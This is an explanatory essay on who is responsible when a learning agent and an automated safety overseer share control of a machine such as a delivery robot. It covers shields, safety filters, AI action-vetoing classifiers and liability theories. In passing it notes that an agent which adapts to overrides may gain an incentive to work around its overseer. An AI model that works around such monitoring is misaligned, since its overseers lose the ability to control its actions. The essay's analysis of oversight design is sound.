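# Who Is Responsible When an Automated Overseer and a Learning Agent Share Control

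## What does it mean for an automated overseer and a learning agent to share control?

A learning agent is a system trained to propose or take actions, such as a robot that drives along pavements or a program that edits files. Nobody can fully predict what a trained system will do in a new situation, so engineers often pair it with an overseer, a second automated system that watches the agent and can block, replace or stop its actions. The overseer usually has a narrower job and a simpler design than the agent. Engineers also call it a shield, a safety filter, a monitor or a run-time assurance system.

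An automated overseer and a learning agent share control when what happens depends on both. The agent chooses an action, and the overseer allows or blocks it. This can make a machine much safer, but it also makes it harder to work out who is responsible for an accident, because different firms may have built the two parts, a third may run the combined system, and a person may have a duty to step in.

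### The control loop

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe the general control loop in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A primary controller (here, the agent) reads the state of the machine and its surroundings, *x*, and outputs a desired command, *u*<sub>des</sub>. The overseer receives both the state and the desired command, then sends the actual command, *u*<sub>act</sub>, to the motors and brakes. If the desired command is safe, the overseer passes it on unchanged. If it isn't, the overseer substitutes another, ideally one as close to the agent's choice as safety allows.

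The overseer's substitute action can be a slight correction, a switch to a backup controller with one trusted manoeuvre, or a stop. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm on a robot arm sets the motion command to zero and locks the joint brakes, which gives up the task for safety. An overseer can also act before the agent chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one version that gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from and another that corrects the choice afterwards. Either version can also change what the agent learns in training. The overseer can also pass control to a person. Someone then has to decide when the agent gets control back. Some overseers return control as soon as the danger has passed, while others wait until a further condition is met, such as a reset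 by a human operator.

An overseer has to check whether a safe way out still exists, which is a stricter test than whether anything has gone wrong so far. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. A vehicle heading straight at an obstacle, with speed *v*, distance *d* and maximum braking *a*, can stop in time if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. It needs 0.75 metres to brake, and if sensing and computing take 0.4 seconds, it travels another 0.6 metres first, for a total of 1.35 metres. An overseer that triggers one metre from a pedestrian therefore acts too late to prevent a collision. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly includes among its safety measures the time from a stop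 command until the robot reaches a verified safe state.

Overseers also make two kinds of error, and tuning an overseer to reduce one tends to increase the other. A miss lets a harmful action through, and a false alarm is an intervention that no danger justifies. Most false alarms only waste time, but some hurt people. Here, a harmful intervention means any case in which the overseer's own action causes the harm. This can happen even after a correct alarm, as when the robot brakes for a real child and a cyclist runs into the back of it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the acceptable balance between misses and false alarms depends on the machine. A lift door that reopens for no reason wastes only a few seconds, so designers can tolerate many false alarms to avoid crushing anyone, whereas a fighter aircraft that pulls up for no reason interrupts its mission.

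### A delivery robot with three firms behind it

The example used throughout is a delivery robot that drives using a learned policy from firm A. Its emergency-stop overseer, from firm B, can intervene when it detects a coming collision and can call for human help. Firm C deploys the robots in a city and employs a remote human supervisor, who watches several of them on a screen and can take over the driving. The accidents in the table are invented, though the first is partly based on a real one.

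| Case | What goes wrong in the loop | The accident |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The agent proposes a harmful action and the overseer passes it | The policy misreads a red signal and the robot drives onto a crossing. The overseer raises no alarm. A bus brakes hard and standing passengers fall. |
| Harmful intervention | The overseer's own action does the damage | A plastic bag blows past the sensors. The overseer stops the robot dead in a cycle lane, and a cyclist hits it. |
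| Late or failed handover | Control passes to a person who does not take it in time | The overseer halts the robot on tram tracks and calls the supervisor, who is busy with another robot and connects after 20 seconds. A tram brakes and a passenger breaks a wrist. |
| Switched-off overseer | Nothing checks the agent's proposals | After a week of needless stops, staff at firm C disable the overseer on a busy route. The robot knocks down a pedestrian whom the overseer would have detected. |

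The real accident took place in Tallinn on 26 October 2026, when a Starship Technologies robot entered a crossing against a red light and a bus driver braked sharply to avoid it. Up to nine passengers were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship said the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's database entry *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Neither account mentions a separate overseer on the robot, so the accident may not have been a miss in the strict sense.

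Still, an overseer would not automatically fix the weakness that the company's explanation points to. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter that uses the same corrupted camera stream as the planner can fail along with it. If firm B's overseer had relied on firm A's camera to read the signal, the bright advertisement could well have fooled both systems. Responsibility would then depend as much on who decided that they should share a camera as on who trained the policy.

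### Four senses of responsibility

Asking who was responsible for an accident can mean several things. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of responsibility, following a classic scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of an outcome. The causes of the bus accident in the table include the policy's error, the overseer's silence and the driver's braking, and listing them does not assign blame. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Firm B's role is to supply an overseer that detects what it is specified to detect, firm C's is to keep it running, and the supervisor's is to answer calls.

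In the 2023 paper, moral responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame. Ryan, Porter and colleagues prefer a milder notion, answerability, in a later paper, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*. A person is answerable for something if others can fairly ask them to justify it, which doesn't mean they are at fault. An engineer at firm B who chose the alarm threshold should be able to explain that choice, and the explanation may be a good one. Answerability seems more useful for overseers, since somebody has to choose a threshold and any threshold lets some harm through.

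Legal responsibility means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment. Someone can easily be responsible in one of the four senses but not in another. Causing an outcome is usually necessary for moral responsibility but not enough for it. Legal responsibility can arise with no personal fault, as when an employer pays for an employee's carelessness. If the supervisor ignores the call from the tram tracks because of a conversation with a colleague, firm C may owe the passenger compensation even though its managers did everything properly. It can also happen that no person meets the conditions for moral responsibility (a responsibility gap), or that someone who had little control gets the blame (a moral crumple zone).

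### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Courts decide what was reasonable partly from industry standards and expert evidence, and as Ryan and colleagues note, a firm that diligently followed good practice has a strong defence. But engineers have reached little agreement on what good practice is for machine learning.

Under strict liability, an injured person must show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm, but need not show that anyone was careless.

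Product liability makes manufacturers, and sometimes sellers, liable for harm caused by defective products. This liability is often strict, but the injured person must still prove a defect, which may be difficult. An overseer that catches nine dangers in ten is not obviously defective because it misses one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, explains that the European Union's new product liability directive expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A firm like B that sells only software could therefore face a product liability claim.

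Joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of several liable parties, who then divide it among themselves. Say the tram passenger's loss is €90,000 and a court puts the shares at 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. If B is bankrupt, the passenger can still collect all €90,000 from A, and A bears the risk of not recovering B's €27,000. If each party were liable only for its own share, the passenger would go without that money.

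Automation bias is the psychological term for the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to overlook what it fails to report. A supervisor might trust a green "all clear" on the dashboard and ignore the red signal in the video feed, or never look at the video because no alarm has sounded. This bears on negligence because a court has to decide how much attention it is reasonable to expect from a person when the machine indicates that nothing is wrong.

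### Who oversees whom

The roles in the delivery-robot example do not carry over directly to other fields. In a Level 3 car, which drives itself under limited conditions such as certain stretches of motorway, the fallback is a person. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes how the driver must be available to resume control if the system fails or reaches the limits of those conditions.

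In some aircraft, a machine corrects a person instead. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, report that the system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions only third. Pilots can switch the system off, and one said during its development that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so and lose the protection. So the situation in the fourth row of the table can result from the one in the second. If staff at firm C turn off an overseer that keeps stopping for plastic bags, firm B's tuning is part of the reason.

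In newer AI systems, one model oversees another. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google pairs its browser's web-browsing agent with a separate model that approves or vetoes each proposed action. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier similarly checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. If three blocks in a row or twenty in a session leave the agent unable to make progress, the user has to approve actions by hand.

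Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the company hired 1,053 testers and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". On these figures, the handover from classifier to user passes control from the better detector to the worse one. That may overstate the problem, since a user who has just seen three blocks in a row is probably more alert than one clicking through routine requests. But the figures make it hard to assume that a system becomes safe, or its maker blameless, when a person takes over.

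### Why nobody can sue the overseer

Ryan and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause harm but cannot be morally answerable for it, because it has no agency of its own. The legal obstacle is that courts hear claims against persons, meaning human beings and organisations with legal personality, such as companies, and an emergency-stop system is neither. It owns nothing to pay damages with, and a fine or a prison sentence would take nothing from it.

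People sometimes speak as if a robot were itself responsible. After the Tallinn accident, an official of the bus company said that the robot had "fled" and that leaving the scene of an accident may be an offence. Starship replied that its data showed the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Whichever account is right, any legal consequence would fall on people or firms, and *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) names Starship as the likely candidate. An Arizona woman who says that a delivery robot knocked her down in 2023 is also suing Starship, according to *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (KYMA, 2026). *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot struck him plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle firm.

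A company is not human either, but unlike an automated overseer, it has assets and is run by people who can change what it does when it loses a lawsuit. Lawmakers could in principle give an overseer legal status and its own compensation fund. But someone would have to pay into the fund, and choosing between firms A, B and C raises the same problem of who is responsible.

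## How does an overseer change what the agent learns?

Developers commonly keep the overseer on during training, so the agent learns in a setting where its worst mistakes have no consequences. This matters if the delivery robot hits somebody and a court has to divide the blame between firm A, which trained the driving policy, and firm B, which built the emergency stop. If the court only checks the log for whether the policy proposed something dangerous or the overseer stepped in wrongly, it assumes that each part would have behaved the same way without the other, which is often false for a learning agent.

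In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) to collect more reward over time. The program makes mistakes as it learns, and some of them, such as a robot hitting a pedestrian, are too harmful to allow.

### Shields in training

Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2017. Engineers first write down a safety rule and a coarse model of how the surroundings can behave. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the machine and its surroundings, and finds the states from which the surroundings could force a violation. The shield forbids any action that might lead to such a state and allows all others. In the paper's example, a water tank holds 100 litres, water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least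 three seconds once it opens. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

The safety proof holds only if the environment matches the model. If the real inflow were 4 litres per second, the tank could overflow even though the shield worked as its designers proved it would. The fault would then lie with whoever wrote or approved the model.

When a shield corrects the agent's choice instead of limiting its options beforehand, the developer must decide what reward to assign to the rejected choice. Suppose the policy proposes full speed and the shield brakes instead. The developer can penalize the proposal, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may still end up in the final policy. Or the developer can credit the proposal with whatever reward the braking earned, in which case "the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". Either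 way, they conclude, the shield has to stay on after training. This dependence has been in the literature from the start, so a developer would find it hard to call it unforeseeable today.

### Why some learning rules ignore overrides

In standard reinforcement learning theory, the policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability that the agent chooses action *a* in state *s*, and the chosen action is always executed. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. In their modified-action decision process, a separate function, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*), gives the probability that action *a* is executed, given the policy and the state. With no overseer, *P*<sub>A</sub> equals π. If an overseer always blocks action *a* in state *s*, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*) is zero, whatever the value of π(*a* | *s*).

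How an agent responds to overrides depends on what its learning rule calculates. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, estimates the value of each action in each state from the equation

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ · E[max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

In Q-learning, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, *s*′, discounted by a factor γ. *P*<sub>A</sub> is not in this equation, so the value is calculated as if the agent could take the best next action even if an overseer would block it. Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be best without an overseer.

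Direct reward maximisation, by contrast, tries out whole policies, adds up the reward each one actually collects, and keeps the policies with the highest totals. Overrides affect those totals, so the method moves away from policies that lose reward by triggering them.

Whether it is better for an agent to ignore changes to its actions or adapt to them depends on the situation. In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a simulated agent crosses a grid and can drink whisky on the way, which earns a small reward but makes most of its later moves random. A Q-learning agent learned to drink the whisky because its calculation left out the random moves, while a direct reward maximiser learned to avoid it. With an overseer, the advantage can reverse, because an agent that adapts to overrides may have an incentive to work around them, and an agent that ignores them has none. Sarsa, another standard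 method, can ignore overrides or take account of future ones, depending on which next action the programmer feeds into the update. Firm A's choice of learning rule therefore affects safety, even if its engineer considered only training speed.

The result for Q-learning requires the agent to record the action that was executed rather than the one it proposed, and to keep executing every action in every state. A strict overseer violates the second condition by blocking dangerous actions. We can then no longer use the result to predict what the agent will propose in the situations where the overseer intervenes.

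### Action aliasing

Many modern systems record the agent's proposed action and treat the overseer as part of the environment. This leads to a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. The overseer corrects many different unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so they all earn the same reward.

In an invented example, a pedestrian is close to the delivery robot, and firm B's overseer caps the robot's speed at 0.5 metres per second. The robot earns 10 points for each metre it covers in the next second and loses 100 points for a collision. Without the overseer, the chance of a collision would be zero at 0.5 metres per second, 20% at 1.0 and 40% at 1.5.

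| Proposed speed (m/s) | Executed speed, overseer on (m/s) | Reward, overseer on | Same, with a penalty for corrections | Expected reward, overseer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 | −5 | −25 |

With the overseer on, all three proposals earn 5 points, so training does not favour the slow one. The policy may even shift towards the fast one, since 1.5 metres per second earns 15 points on an empty pavement and neural networks tend to generalise to similar situations. If somebody later switches the overseer off, a proposal that earned as much as any other in training has an expected reward of −25.

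*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for an overseer that switches to a fixed backup manoeuvre. Once the overseer takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the agent's policy, so the agent gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention.

The usual remedy is to subtract points in proportion to the size of the correction. The fourth column of the table does this at 10 points per metre per second, which makes the slow proposal score highest. But the penalty depends on how far the overseer moved the command, which is a poor guide to how badly the accident would have hurt someone. The remedy also requires firm B to make its overseer's changes available to firm A's training software.

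Some developers leave out the penalty on purpose. *FAITH* (2026) describes a system that trains its policy through a safety filter and puts no safety term in the task reward, so that caution and performance do not compete within the policy. This design is sensible if the policy will always run with the filter, but it would be a bad choice if somebody might later run the policy alone.

### What happens when the overseer is gone

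An early comparison used the computer game Snake. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to steer one snake against another, with a shield that blocked moves too likely to end in a crash. An "uninformed" shield only blocked the moves, while an "informed" shield also deducted 100 points for each blocked move. All the shielded agents outscored the unshielded one during training. The researchers then had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. These are the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged risky play:

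| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Uninformed shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed, strict shield | 776 | 919 |
| Informed, lenient shield | 741 | 925 |

When tested without the shield, the agent that had trained without it did best. Penalties closed only part of the gap, perhaps because the shield punished moves that might cause a crash several steps later, and the agent had trouble connecting those moves to the crash. The results with the shield on, in the right-hand column, matter more for responsibility. The four agents perform almost identically there, so if firm A tests its robot only with the overseer running, it will not find out how much the policy depends on the overseer.

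Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found a much larger effect in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. In their hardest test, three simulated robots start on a circle and must each reach the opposite side, past four obstacles. During training, a central filter that observes every robot makes the smallest change to their commands that prevents a collision. The researchers trained a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard method, then ran it without the filter for 300 episodes. Every robot reached its goal, but at least one collision occurred in 98.3% of the episodes.

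The reward included a 30-point deduction for hitting an obstacle or another robot. With the filter on, that deduction never applied. A developer in this position could truthfully tell a court that it had penalised collisions in training, even though the policy had learned nothing from the penalty.

Gadipudi and colleagues' own method learns values only from the safe actions that the robots executed. It also constructs artificial near-collisions, which filtered training runs rarely contain, and trains the policy to copy what the filter would do in each. With robots that sensed only their immediate surroundings, the resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered episodes on the training scenes. Most of the improvement seems to come from the copying. In the hardest test, learning from executed actions alone still left collisions in 8% of episodes, whereas adding the copying step to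 soft actor-critic eliminated them. A rival method that relies on penalties collided in 44% of episodes in that test and rarely reached its goals.

The method has limits. Oddly, policies that could see the whole scene collided in 7–8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles. The policy from the hardest test also collided in 7% of episodes when run with sixteen robots. In 18 flights with small drones, two drones touched once, and the drones got their positions from motion-capture cameras rather than their own sensors. The 98% figure comes from a deliberately crowded crossing, and a delivery robot on a quiet pavement would presumably hit things far less often. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can have no collisions in training and be very dangerous on its own.

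### When the agent can safely ignore safety

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They prove that a developer can train an agent without regard for safety, behind a suitable overseer, and the pair will still approach the best performance any safe policy could achieve.

The idea behind the proof is simple. Their ideal overseer leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy would pass through it untouched and earn its full reward. The overseer also replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so no policy can earn more by being reckless. Training behind the overseer is therefore a search for the best safe behaviour, whether or not the agent can tell safe from unsafe. The theorem needs these assumptions:

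- The overseer blocks every action that could lead to a state from which safety is no longer certain, and it changes nothing else.
- Every training run starts in a state from which the machine can still stay safe.
- Rewards are bounded, and neither the rewards nor the behaviour of the surroundings changes over time.
- The learning method would find a near-optimal policy in an ordinary problem without an overseer.
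- The overseer never changes, and the same overseer stays on after training.

The theorem and the 98% result could both be true of the same policy, because Oh and colleagues describe how the agent and overseer behave together, while Gadipudi and colleagues measured what the agent does alone.

The bigger doubt is whether anyone can build the overseer the theorem describes. Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated car. One simulated each proposed action, followed by a backup manoeuvre, to check that the car could still reach a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The other used a neural network to estimate danger and allowed some violations, though fewer than the methods without a filter. With either approximation, the car performed at least as well as with standard training.

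The car's perfect record depended on it always being safe once stopped. The delivery robot can hurt people by stopping, as it did on tram tracks and in a cycle lane in the earlier examples. City streets also change over time, which violates another assumption. So the theorem supports firm A's decision to train with the overseer on, but it doesn't show that the robot is safe in a city.

### Adding or changing an overseer later

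Adding an overseer to an agent that trained without one can also cause problems. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated four-legged robots raced past each other to a touchdown line. In one version of the game, adding a filter to policies trained without one raised the share of violation-free games by up to 22.4 percentage points but did little for the robots' win rates. The policies kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them. In another version, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter cut one method's win rate from 68% to 46%, while its share of violation-free games stayed at about 69%. Results varied a lot between training runs, so this single comparison is only weak evidence that adding an overseer doesn't always make a machine safer.

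An overseer's correction can put the agent in a situation it has never learned to handle. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compares two filters on a real robot. A common type often pushed the robot into states unlike those in its training data, and the policy struggled to recover. A filter that only slowed the robot along its planned path had a 37% higher success rate. If firm B's overseer swerves the robot onto unfamiliar gravel and firm A's policy then drives it into a wall, the log will show a correct intervention followed by a bad proposal. Blaming only firm A would overlook the intervention's part in causing the crash.

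Some newer designs couple the two parts even more closely. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes a filter that intervenes less when a monitor rates the policy as trustworthy in the current situation. This should reduce needless interventions. But if the monitor overrates the policy, the filter will be most lenient when the policy is wrong, and the resulting miss will be hard to attribute to either part.

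### Who decides, and who must warn whom

Firm A usually decides whether to train with the overseer on. Doing so is defensible because it prevents accidents during training, and Oh and colleagues' theorem gives it some theoretical support. But firm A can also test how its policy behaves without the overseer, which Gadipudi and colleagues measured with only 300 simulated episodes per setting. It seems fair to expect firm A to run this test and answer for the result, particularly as a developer may be tempted to rely on another firm's precautions instead of paying for its own.

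Training a policy with an overseer also affects who is to blame for the fourth accident in the earlier table, where staff at firm C disable the overseer and the robot knocks down a pedestrian. Uber had similarly disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Firm C's staff may have believed that the robot drove well by itself and the overseer was only a backup. But if firm A trained the policy with the overseer running, the overseer was part of what made the robot drive well. Firm C should bear a large share of the blame if firm A had told it never to run the policy alone. If firm A's manual called the overseer an "additional layer of protection", much of the blame should move to firm A.

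Updates need the same care as removal. Suppose firm B responds to complaints about needless stops by raising its speed cap near pedestrians from 0.5 to 1.0 metres per second. A policy that already proposes 0.5 will drive as before, but one that learned to propose 1.5, because the overseer always corrected it, will now drive at 1.0, with a 20% chance of a collision on the figures above. Firm A has changed nothing, and firm B's update might have passed every test with a different policy. Neither firm should therefore be free to update its part without a new test of the two parts together, and their contract should name the firm that runs the test.

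Each firm's duty to warn the others depends on what it knows. Firm A knows how it trained the policy, so it should tell B and C which version of the overseer was on during training and what happens without it. Firm B should tell A and C what conditions its overseer was designed for. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* points out that a filter keeps acting outside those conditions but its guarantees no longer hold, and firm C can't see the difference by watching the robot on the pavement. Firm C knows how often the robot stops for plastic bags and whether staff have started to switch the overseer off. It should report both, because A and B can't fix problems they haven't heard about.

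All three also need a log of both the policy's proposals and the commands the robot carried out. If the log contains only the executed commands, an unsafe policy behind a good overseer looks the same as a safe one. If it contains both, an engineer could notice weeks before an accident that the policy keeps proposing 1.5 metres per second next to pedestrians.

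## What makes a party responsible, and can its share be measured?

A log of proposals and executed commands lets an engineer reconstruct what each part of the delivery robot did before an accident. To name a responsible person or firm, we also need a view about what makes someone responsible. To divide the blame, we need a way to compare contributions. Philosophers have mostly studied what makes someone responsible, while computer scientists have proposed formulas for dividing the blame.

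### Contribution and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person contributed to the outcome in the right way and knew enough about what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a button on the wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Whether John is to blame plausibly depends on whether he was aware of what the button does, what makes pressing it wrong, what might happen to Mary, and the option of leaving it alone.

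Philosophers disagree about how specific John's foresight must be. A strict view requires him to have believed that Mary might break her arm, while a looser view requires only that he believed someone might get hurt. The difference matters for learning agents because nobody at firm A could have foreseen that its policy would misread a particular signal beside a particular advertisement, but everyone there knew that a policy can misread signals.

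Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John took the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the staff booklet unread, most philosophers would still blame him. Staff at firm C who switch off the overseer without opening firm A's manual are in much the same position. Some philosophers, however, hold that John is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew it was wrong to throw the booklet away. Few people who skip a manual think they are doing wrong, so this view would excuse many careless people. Courts avoid that result in negligence cases by considering what a reasonable person would have known.

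The other condition comes in more and less demanding versions. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the person caused or contributed to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires control over one's own action. A still more demanding version also requires control over the consequences, and the best-known argument about responsibility for learning machines depends on this version.

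### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible only if they have suitable control over their behaviour and its consequences. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has this control. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
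3. The developers of a learning machine lose control of it. They can test a neural network but cannot read what it has learned, and a machine that keeps learning in use may behave differently after the test.
4. Human supervisors cannot restore control if the machine has better information than they do or acts too fast, or if supervision costs too much.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

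So some harms will occur that nobody controlled, and holding anyone responsible for them would be unjust. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child.

The argument fits the delivery robot only in part. If firm A freezes the policy before release, the robot does not keep learning in the street. A human supervisor may be too slow to prevent a collision, but firm B's overseer may be fast enough. Nobody at the three firms chooses each movement, but together the firms decide which movements are possible. This reply is weaker if the overseer is itself a learned model, like the classifier in Claude Code, because nobody can read what the overseer has learned either.

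*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that people can be responsible for consequences they could not control. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. According to the chapter, the driver is responsible despite being unable to steer during the seizure, because they knew of the risk and chose to drive anyway. People who use autonomous cars or weapons can likewise foresee the kind of accident that might happen, even though they cannot predict the particular one.

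Matthias anticipates a version of this reply in a footnote. Knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their optimum does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors, so Matthias thinks such statistics do not help to assign responsibility. But requiring a guarantee seems too strict. We expect haulage firms to answer for their lorries' brakes even though nobody can guarantee that the brakes will hold.

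The epilepsy example doesn't quite refute Matthias, though, because the driver did have control earlier, when deciding whether to get into the car. The disagreement is about whether deciding to use a risky machine gives someone enough control over what it does later. For a delivery robot it probably does, since the firms choose its routes, its top speed and its overseer, and its likely accidents are the familiar ones that vehicles cause. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. It adds that this might not matter much, because engineers can often fix the fault without punishing anyone, and a funeral can affirm the worth of someone who died. A bereaved family may well find that inadequate if they also want an explanation.

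In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend "strict moral answerability", under which the person who sets the terms on which an AI agent works must answer for the harm it does, even without being at fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. In their example, a research leader's AI secretary forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. The leader did not control or foresee that message. Baum and colleagues think we should judge whether the leader's instructions protected confidentiality as well as the job required, and whether the leader checked the results and revised the instructions. But answerability is milder than blame, so anyone who thinks a death calls for blame will find that it only partly closes the responsibility gap.

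Baum and colleagues also expect their approach to produce several responsible parties, since the provider of an AI system and the organisation that deploys it each have their own duties. Philosophers call the difficulty of judging how responsible each party is in such cases the problem of many hands. The Cambridge chapter illustrates it with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights for the captain.

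Accidents involving an agent and an overseer will more often resemble the ferry case than Matthias's lift. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. In the delivery robot case, firm A knows that its policy relies on the overseer, but firm C controls the switch, so neither firm has both until A warns C.

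### The moral crumple zone

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for instance, newspapers blamed operators whose control room did not directly display the water level in a critical tank.

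Elish accepts that the operators' actions made that accident worse, but objects to explaining it by their actions alone. A moral crumple zone can be hard to recognise because the people blamed did contribute to the harm. The passenger would not have broken a wrist if the remote supervisor had answered the call from the tram tracks at once, or if firm C had given each supervisor fewer robots to watch. However, the accident log records only the unanswered call.

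The Cambridge chapter's argument makes this mistake easier to make. It treats the user as the most obvious person to hold responsible, because the user knows what can go wrong and goes ahead anyway. The same reasoning could apply to the supervisor, who took the job knowing that robots sometimes stop in dangerous places. Unless we also consider what a person could realistically have done, a standard intended to close the responsibility gap may blame the lowest-paid person involved.

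But people don't always blame the nearest human most. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave 50 participants a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system decides to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. In a second study, which included a version where the user ordered the hacking, the user got 87 and the AI 47. When another version included the AI's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but they did not see the AI as less of one.

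The humans in these stories gave orders rather than watching for errors, so the studies do not test Elish's claim directly. But they suggest that the blame a human receives depends on who else is in the story. A jury will probably blame the supervisor more if it never hears about firm B's alarm threshold.

### An experiment with fewer choices

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues examined how much responsibility supervisors feel when an automated system limits what they can do. The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone. In each, a sound announced a critical situation such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions selectable, or only four, two or one. It removed unsafe actions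 and always left the correct one, except in the last video, where every action led to a crash so that all participants would experience at least one.

Participants with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six options, who did not differ significantly from one another. The single-option group also chose correctly most often and decided fastest, while accuracy was similar across the other three groups. All groups held the developer about equally responsible. According to the paper's abstract, the responsibility participants assigned to the AI did not change between groups, but its results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

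The accuracy result is unsurprising, because participants with one option only had to click on the correct answer. The experiment does not show how they would have done with an AI that sometimes removed the right action. People with several options may have felt more responsible partly because they made more mistakes in the first nine videos and so caused more crashes.

Felt responsibility is useful evidence about design because it indicates whether supervisors think their decisions matter. That belief might affect how carefully they watch, although the experiment did not measure this. A supervisor at firm C whose only button is "resume" has roughly the same role as someone in the single-option group, and may well feel like a bystander.

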